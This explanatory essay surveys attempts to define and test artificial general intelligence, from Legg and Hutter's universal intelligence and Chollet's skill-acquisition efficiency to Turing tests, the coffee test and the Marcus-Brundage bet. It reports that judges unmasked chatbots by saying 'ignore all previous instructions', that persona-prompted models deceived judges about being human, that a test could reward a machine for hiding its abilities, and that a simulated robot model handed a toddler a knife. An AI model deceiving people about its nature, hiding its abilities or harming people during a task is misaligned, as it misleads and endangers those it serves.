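These reference machines are absurd, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A definition of a natural machine would let us exclude the others, but nobody has found one. We could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Choosing a reference machine in effect means choosing which tasks matter most, and Legg and Hutter had hoped to replace that choice with something more principled.

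Even with a sensible machine, it isn't obvious that simple environments should count for so much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. A single environment of complexity 100 has a weight of about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. Looking after a toddler would surely take more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent's skill at it would make almost no difference to its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It may be wise to expect the world to follow simple rules, but that doesn't seem to make success at simple tasks worth more.

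Another objection is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K in general. To prove that a program is the shortest one that does a job, one has to show that every shorter program fails. Some of those programs are still running, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop. People can find short programs, but they usually can't be sure that no shorter one exists. Legg and Veness worked on a way to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The 2007 paper suggests generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by the program's length.

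Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had instead defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good reply, because scientists often estimate quantities they can't calculate exactly. But an estimate needs a definite quantity to estimate, so the dependence on the reference machine is the more serious objection.

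### The range of human tasks

People might not score well on a test of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that much of the human brain processes information from the human senses and is therefore "quite specialized", and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. Chollet agrees that people are specialised but concludes that researchers should measure AI systems against the range of tasks that people can do, rather than against all possible environments.

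One of his examples of its limits involves finding routes on a map. When people are asked for the shortest route through a small number of points, they quickly find one that is close to the best possible, mostly by eye. When they are asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that follows the crude rule of always going next to the farthest point. The two problems are mathematically similar, but our ancestors often had to find short routes and presumably never needed the longest one.

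Spatial reasoning is another example. People are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much less good with solid ones, and practically helpless in four dimensions. They rely on ways of seeing that evolved for moving around on the ground, while a computer program can treat a fourth dimension as one more column of numbers.

Chollet compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna, yet they can climb Everest, swim the Channel and play basketball. They can't function on the surface of Venus or in most other places in the universe. Human thought can likewise handle problems far from those that shaped it, such as linear algebra, but not every possible problem. Chollet therefore takes "general" to mean about as broad as human abilities. He admits that preferring one range of tasks to another is subjective, but argues that people currently know how to assess only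 the human range, and that they probably wouldn't recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities had no overlap with their own.

Most definitions of AGI use roughly this range of tasks. Its advantage is that people have already done every task in it, so nobody can object that the goal is impossible.

### Whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks people should stop calling human intelligence general. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* quotes him as saying he hates the term AGI because "humans are highly specialized". He thinks people fail to notice this because there are problems they cannot imagine.

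According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said "we suck at" because playing well requires searching a vast tree of possible moves and people don't have enough memory for that.

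Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

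Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered Hassabis in February 2026. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter much if brains were, because people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Neither side's standard separates general systems from narrow ones very well. An ordinary laptop would come close to meeting Hassabis's, because with unlimited time and memory it could try one program after another, looking for one that fits the data. Nothing could meet his critics' standard. There are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways to label just 300 items "yes" or "no", and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. Any finite system can therefore handle only a negligible fraction of the possible problems, and by this standard a person is no more general than a thermostat. The two differ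 only when we count tasks that actually arise and limit the time allowed to a reasonable amount. People can learn an enormous number of those tasks, far more than any other animal can, so Hassabis is right that the range of things people can learn is wide, although LeCun is right that it has limits.

Chess is weak evidence for LeCun's claim that human abilities are narrow. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, loses to a program that runs on a phone, but this shows only that people play chess poorly by a machine's standards. Four-dimensional puzzles are better evidence, because people can barely attempt them.

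Both men accept that brains are specialised to some degree, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the meaning of "general" still matters because the word helps name the goal of a whole field. In their view, researchers who treat people as the model of generality may aim to imitate them, which would be too modest. The paper proposes a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The paper measures this by how quickly the system learns new tasks.

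The same paper argues that the best systems will be specialists. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and a network trained on several tasks at once can get worse at some of them when the tasks require conflicting changes to its connections. LeCun and his co-authors would therefore use different AIs to fold proteins and laundry.

Their proposal still raises the question of scope. As written, it covers more than most definitions of AGI do, since it includes every human task and others besides. The paper responds that the system only has to be able to learn each task, and doesn't have to be good at all of them from the start. But many people would call a machine that could learn any human job an AGI. The paper also leaves it to others to define "useful tasks", and mentions economic value and social agreement as options.

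The case for specialists is also weak because the paper allows that one system might match them if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right part. That system could handle both a protein and a basket of laundry. The argument is therefore mostly about how to build such systems, and it gives little reason to think that a single system couldn't cover the human range.

### How much each task counts

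People who agree that "general" means the human range of tasks can still disagree about how much each task should count. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them gives a lot of weight to the unpaid cooking and child care people do at home, while weighting by wages gives that work hardly any.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks "general" covers. Majumdar holds that a system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. Majumdar calls claims that leave out the distribution "not false but undefined".

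Whether a system passes a test can depend on which tasks the test contains. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6, and a system scores 0.9 at translating letters and 0.2 at repairing boilers. It passes if every task is a translation and fails if every task is a boiler repair. This proof is valid but shows very little, because nobody would treat a distribution with only one task as a test of generality.

Another of Majumdar's theorems is closer to real disputes. Suppose a definition lets a system fail on up to 5 percent of tasks, and the system can't repair boilers. Then moving slightly more than 5 percent of the total weight onto boiler repair makes the claim of AGI false. Majumdar overstates the result by calling such changes arbitrarily small, since the construction in the proof needs a change larger than the allowed failure rate. Still, reasonable people could easily differ by six percentage points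 over how much manual work to include.

Requiring a system to pass under every possible distribution does not solve the problem, because no person could meet that standard for the full range of human tasks. One of those distributions consists entirely of the system's worst task, so the system would have to pass every task in the family.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that even research definitions that grade systems by both performance and generality have not settled which tasks should count or how to sample them. The idea of AGI can still be useful without agreement on this. People disagree about how to weigh a city's rents against its weather, but a city that is better on both is better whatever the weights. Similarly, a claim of AGI is stronger if it holds whether tasks are weighted by hours, by wages or equally. If it holds under only one of these weightings,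 whoever makes the claim should say which.

### Whether bodily tasks count

How much weight manual work gets depends largely on whether physical tasks count at all. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan contrast this with Microsoft's remark that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance "at all tasks". A system that could do only desk jobs might meet Google DeepMind's definition but would clearly fail the one Microsoft reports.

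There are good reasons to leave physical tasks out. People paralysed from the neck down still have general intelligence. Failing a physical task also doesn't necessarily show a lack of intelligence, since a robot may drop a cup because of a weak motor or a worn grip.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks isn't general if it leaves out things like walking. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easiest, such as moving around, is hard for computers, while things people find hard, such as playing chess, are comparatively easy for them. Walking feels effortless because evolution has had so long to refine it, but the brain still has to do a lot of work to keep a person upright. If "cognitive" just means "feels like thinking", it excludes some of the most difficult things that brains do. Many jobs also mix physical and cognitive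 tasks. A nurse who puts a needle into a vein is looking, planning, reassuring the patient and moving her hands at the same time.

The example of paralysis suggests a fair way to test a machine. A paralysed person lacks working control of a body, so researchers should give the machine a body and see whether it can use it. A simulated body would be enough, and it would rule out mechanical faults as the cause of a failure.

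If a language model could use a simulated humanoid to complete a few physical tasks, that would be evidence that such models aren't limited to words. It would be much weaker evidence that they match people at physical work, because those tasks are a tiny sample of the physical things people do, and a simulated robot can't cause real injuries or damage. If the model failed, the failure wouldn't count against a claim of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks. But that claim wouldn't be evidence that machines are about to replace plumbers and nurses.

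## Tests that rest on one demanding task

If there were a task that only a general intelligence could do, that task alone could serve as the test, and nobody would need to weigh thousands of tasks against one another. Researchers call such a task "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for any one problem would give a fast method for all the others. If translation were AI-complete, a machine that translated as well as a person could do everything else a person can do.

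Translation was once a popular candidate for such a test. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that to translate "the box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box, a translator has to know that toy boxes fit inside playpens but not writing pens. Facts like this are endless, so it seemed that a good translator would have to know most of what people know. But programs that could only translate became useful to millions of people before large language models arrived.

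The analogy between AI-complete tasks and NP-complete problems fails on its most important point, because mathematicians have proved that NP-complete problems can be converted into one another, and nobody has proved anything similar about translating, driving or understanding a story. People usually call a task AI-complete because they notice how much knowledge and skill they use to do it, but a machine may do it another way.

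### Chess and pronouns

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by examining up to 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

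In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to rule out such shortcuts. It uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The sentences are almost identical, so a program that only counts which words occur together should do no better than chance, while a person who knows about trophies and suitcases finds both easy.

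At the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58 percent of the pronouns right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences were getting about 90 percent, close to the human score, though some of them couldn't hold a conversation.

### The imitation game

Turing's 1950 proposal looks harder to pass by a narrow route, because a judge can bring up any subject that people can discuss in writing. In the version that became standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. Turing also forecast that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast didn't set a pass mark.

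In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each judge had five minutes to talk to a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen. The systems were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The study covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

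Some models got only some background information and a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also got the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

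| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed by the usual criterion when they had the persona. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't just guessing.

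The judges paid little attention to intelligence in the ordinary sense. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when judges took a witness's ignorance as a sign that it was human. Judges also did well when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this.

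Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. Their own results are the best evidence for this. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more intelligent, and GPT-4o, which can write computer programs, did no better than ELIZA. In reply to one form of this objection, they argue that surface tricks can't explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person talking to the same judge. But if judges decide mostly by style, a machine can win by writing in a style that seems more human than the person's.

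A longer game might be harder for the machine to pass. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. Participants took more than five minutes on average to decide, so short games may overstate how well a machine imitates a person. However, Temtsin tested GPT-4, an older model, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. *Who are you?* describes a much larger game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and guessed correctly 68 percent of the time. That is just within Turing's forecast, although the players had nobody to compare their partner with.

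Machines can pass a short Turing test with ordinary judges. A test with expert judges, hours of questions and a prize for catching the machine would be much better evidence of broad ability, but it would still reward a machine for hiding what it can do. Turing saw this problem, and in one of his imagined exchanges the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

### Coffee, college and originality

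Other proposals require a machine to do something besides talk. The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee (Gunz, 2026, *The robot coffee test*). To pass, a robot must go into a stranger's house, find the kitchen, work out how the coffee machine operates, find the coffee and a mug, and make a cup.

Robots can now do much of what this test requires, but only separately. Electronics360's *AI robot tackles coffee-making while also tackling real-world challenges* (2025) describes a robot at Edinburgh University that makes coffee and adapts to obstacles, and TechSpot describes another, called Memo, preparing an espresso in a Californian kitchen. Unfamiliar homes are harder, but robots are getting better at those too. According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe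 maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and a robot using it then succeeded 91 percent of the time in real interiors new to it. None of these results meets the whole test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, with an unfamiliar machine and without rehearsal.

Knowing how to make coffee is also different from doing it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in everyday situations, first as text and then through the controls of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in text, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary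 use, but the results do show that a good written answer is weak evidence of competence in a kitchen.

Goertzel's robot student test is broader. It requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as human students, and earn a degree. Earning a degree is hardly a single task, since it involves years of lectures, essays, laboratory work and arguments with other students. The examinations are probably the easiest part for current models. AGI Society lists a score of 57.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, using tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. Most professors would do badly on it outside their own field. But a model that learned the material from millions of documents hasn't shown that it could learn a new subject from a term of classes, and no examination score shows that a robot could manage the laboratory work.

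Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. Under the Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001, a machine counts as creative if it reliably produces something that its designers can't explain from its design and what they put into it. This was a demanding standard for programs that people wrote by hand. For a large neural network, the result depends more on what counts as an explanation than on what the machine can do. The designers can rarely explain why the network wrote one sentence instead of another, and its mistakes are often as hard to explain as its poems. But if "explain" means tracing every calculation, the designers can do so for any output, and no program could ever pass.

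### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Agreeing on a list of tasks in advance makes a claim harder to satisfy by accident. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, agreed on such a list for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

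Shortened, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write accurate short biographies and obituaries.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
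7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The list leaves out robotics, because neither man wanted the bet to depend on hardware. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task if this takes only roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

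The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will settle it. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. AI has since progressed fastest on the mathematical tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is a strong candidate for the ninth task, and putting the proof into checkable form is the kind of work the tenth requires, although the bet asks for success on 20 papers out of 20. But as AGI Society notes, a stronger internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then helped formalize and verify it. Successes by different models don't show that any one of them is general. The books and screenplays raise another difficulty, because the judges' verdict will depend partly on their taste.

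### General relativity from what was known in 1911

Hassabis proposed perhaps the most demanding test in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis said a system that could do this would be AGI.

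Much of the material for general relativity was already in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein still had to see that these belonged together and find the right equations, which took him four more years.

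Several groups have trained "vintage" models on old text, and none has come close to a breakthrough like Einstein's. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, which Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it experimental results that had puzzled physicists and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without following the ideas through.

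Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931 and filtered out documents that seemed too modern. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still got into the model, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a later editor's introduction. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has a cutoff much closer to Hassabis's 1911, but Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913, so the two extra years could matter a great deal.

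These models' failures are weak evidence about AI in general, because the models are small and the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough text from before 1931 to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model restricted to text from before 1912 would presumably have less to learn from.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models have no mechanism for abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis that would explain an observation. They are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but Einstein had very little data to find patterns in. An experiment that 张 describes supports part of this argument. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each.

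In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, but added that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Einstein also drew on published ideas, so the AI's work may differ from his only in degree.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency called the AI effect. For example, in 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He thought this showed that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings, and not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

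On one reading of the AI effect, critics move the goalposts by naming a new task whenever a machine does the last one, so no machine could ever satisfy them. On the other, the task was never good evidence of intelligence, and people found this out by seeing how a machine did it. The second reading is clearly right for chess, because Deep Blue really could not do anything else.

The complaint that critics move the goalposts is stronger when one system keeps succeeding. A critic can fairly dismiss three programs as narrow if one plays chess, another translates and a third resolves pronouns. But when a single language model does all three, dismissing each success separately ignores their combined evidence of generality. Writing down a standard beforehand also helps to distinguish principled critics from stubborn ones. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus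 answered with the criteria he had agreed with Brundage almost two years earlier.

### Passing without being general

A system may do the task by a narrow method. Block's lookup table is the extreme case, but small shortcuts are common. In one Winograd schema, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without knowing anything about storms.

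Contamination, the leaking of test material into what a system learned from, is harder to detect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical episodes and two invented ones. In the relativity episode, for example, the right answer was Einstein's theory rather than Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right in 87 percent of trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48 percent, about chance, when the researchers disguised them. Its accuracy also fell on the invented episodes, so memory can't explain the whole drop. On relativity, it stayed at 100 percent even with the names disguised, because it could recognise the theory from its algebra. Just asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would therefore show very little.

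Training aimed at the test can produce a real skill that doesn't extend to other tasks. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee to produce training data for humanoids. That is a sensible way to build a useful machine, but Wozniak's test was interesting because a person can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen without months of coaching. A robot trained on a huge number of coffee demonstrations may pass the test and still be unable to make toast.

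Saturation is a problem with the test, even if every success on it is genuine. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A better model could hardly score much higher, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much better a new model is. A pass-or-fail test saturates even sooner. Several chess programs can now beat every human player, and their victories don't show which of them, if any, is more general.

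### What a pass or a failure shows

How strongly a pass suggests that a system is general depends on how often systems that aren't general would also pass. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being general, and a general system would pass the test 95 percent of the time. The table shows how the result should change the 10 percent estimate.

| Chance that a system that isn't general passes | Chance that the system is general if it passes | Chance that it is general if it fails |
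|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

Calling a task AI-complete means claiming that the figure in the first column is close to zero. People made that claim about chess and were wrong. Failure is still strong evidence against generality in both rows, because its strength as evidence depends mainly on how reliably general systems pass. If a machine's makers say it can do whatever an ordinary adult can do, including housework, and it repeatedly fails to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, their claim is false.

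Failing a task is evidence against general intelligence only if nearly everyone can do the task. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test, and they were all generally intelligent, so a machine's failure would not be evidence that it lacks general intelligence. Passing would be far more impressive than making a cup of coffee, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training text, but it still wouldn't show that the machine could follow a film or look after a child.

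A failure also has to reflect the system's ability rather than how it was set up. GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games against people when it was given bare instructions, and anyone who had tested it only that way would have concluded that it couldn't pass the Turing test.

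## Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning

Developers who know in advance what a test will be can often get a machine to pass it without making the machine any more general. To prevent this, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed in 2019 defining a machine's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, rather than how skilled it already is.

### How developers can buy skill

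Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they know about. They can build their own knowledge into it, as programmers do when they write a simple chatbot's answer to every question they expect, or they can give it more and more training data.

A machine needs very little intelligence to become skilled at a task if it has enough data. For example, a program could store situations from a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, it would find the most similar one in its table and take the same action. It would never get better at judging similarity, but its developers could run the game as often as they liked to generate more examples, until almost every situation was close to one in the table. The program would then play extremely well but be useless at everything else.

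Chollet thought the game-playing systems of the time were more like this than their publicity suggested. OpenAI Five, which played the online battle game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

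In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, developers can make a system very good at a task they know in advance, without making it better at anything else.
2. So skill at a known task doesn't show that a system can learn other tasks or cope with change.
3. Intelligence is the ability to learn other tasks and cope with change.
4. So a measure of intelligence must take account of what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differed from the practice.

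The second step follows from the first, but the argument applies better to some tasks than to others. Nobody has unlimited data about driving in real traffic, and Chollet cites a project in which 30 million examples weren't enough to teach a network to drive. Skill at driving in an unfamiliar city is therefore better evidence of generalization than skill at a video game.

The third step is a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". Someone who calls a machine intelligent if it does difficult things well has no reason to accept it. Chollet grants that other definitions may be valid and defends his own as a useful guide for people who want to build flexible machines.

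If Chollet is right, adding tasks to a test doesn't make it a test of intelligence, because developers who know all the tasks can prepare for each one. To show intelligence, a system would have to learn a broad range of tasks that its developers haven't seen.

### Degrees of generalization

Generalization means handling situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four degrees of it.

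| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that leave nothing uncertain | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen |
| Broad | Situations nobody foresaw, across a wide group of related tasks | A robot that passes Wozniak's coffee test, or a car that can drive itself anywhere |
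| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A person |

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization over the range of tasks that people deal with. In 2019 he thought arguably no AI system had reached even broad generalization. Today's language models have a much better claim to it, since people constantly give them requests that their developers didn't foresee.

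A situation can be new to a system without being new to the person who built it. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The program could solve a puzzle it had never processed, but Evans knew what such puzzles were like and had worked out how to solve them. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations new to the system "system-centric" generalization, and the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer "developer-aware" generalization.

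People have both abilities, if evolution counts as their developer.

A good test of a language model has to be new to the developers and missing from the training data. The training data may contain test questions that the developers have never seen, a problem known as contamination.

### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system already has before it practices a task, and experience is that practice.

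The formal definition separates a learner from what it produces. During training, the learner responds to situations and gets feedback. It then produces a "skill program", which has to handle new situations without the learner's help. If a company trains a neural network to play a game, for example, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. Only the learner can be intelligent in Chollet's sense. He compares the skill program to the ink and paper that record a theorem's proof.

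His formula for the intelligence of a learner is:

I<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,scope</sub> = Avg<sub>T∈scope</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>C∈Cur<sub>T</sub><sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup></sub> [ P<sub>C</sub> · GD<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,T,C</sub> / ( P<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,T</sub> + E<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,T,C</sub> ) ] ]

where:

- IS is the intelligent system (the learner), and I is its score.
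- T is a task, scope is the set of tasks, and Avg is the average over all of them.
- θ<sub>T</sub> is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task T.
- ω<sub>T</sub> is the value of reaching that level. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people.
- C is a curriculum, which is the whole series of situations, responses and feedback in training. Cur<sub>T</sub><sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup> is the set of curricula after which the system produces a good enough skill program.
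- P<sub>C</sub> is the probability of the curriculum C, and Σ means that one adds up the results for all the curricula in the set. A curriculum that ends in failure adds nothing, so a learner that succeeds only half the time loses marks.
- GD<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,T,C</sub> is the generalization difficulty of the task.
- P<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,T</sub> is the system's priors, which have nothing to do with the probability P<sub>C</sub> despite the shared letter.
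- E<sup>θ<sub>T</sub></sup><sub>IS,T,C</sub> is the system's experience.

A second version of the formula replaces the good-enough level with the highest level of skill that the system can reach.

The last three quantities all use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Chollet writes it as H. H(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it is given b. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that is good enough at the task, and TrainSol the shortest one that does perfectly on the training situations. With some of the labels left out:

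- Priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS at the start)] / H(Sol)
- Experience = the sum over all training steps of [H(Sol | IS) − H(Sol | IS, new data)] / H(Sol)
- Generalization difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS at the start) / H(Sol)

Suppose the solution to a task is 100 bits long. If someone who already had the system would need only 40 more bits to write the solution, the system's priors are 0.6. Knowledge that doesn't help with the task adds almost nothing to this value, so it barely counts against the system.

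Chollet counts as experience only information that is relevant to the task and that the system hasn't yet absorbed. A fast learner that picks up everything it needs in the first 10 steps of a 100-step course gains no experience from the remaining 90, while a slow learner that needs the whole course gains experience from every step.

Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples is a poor guide to the test. In Chollet's example, a program learning to label points on a line is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is to call only positive numbers true, but this fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet describes generalization difficulty as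 the fraction of the solution that the training rule explains, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained, which is clearly what he means.

To see how the formula rewards efficiency, suppose two systems are certain to reach the same skill at one task, with a generalization difficulty of 0.8 for each. System A has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, while system B has 0.6 of each.

- A's ratio is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4.
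- B's ratio is 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.67.

A is six times as intelligent as B on this task, although they would score the same on a test of skill. B's priors and experience add up to more than 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times, and each repetition counts.

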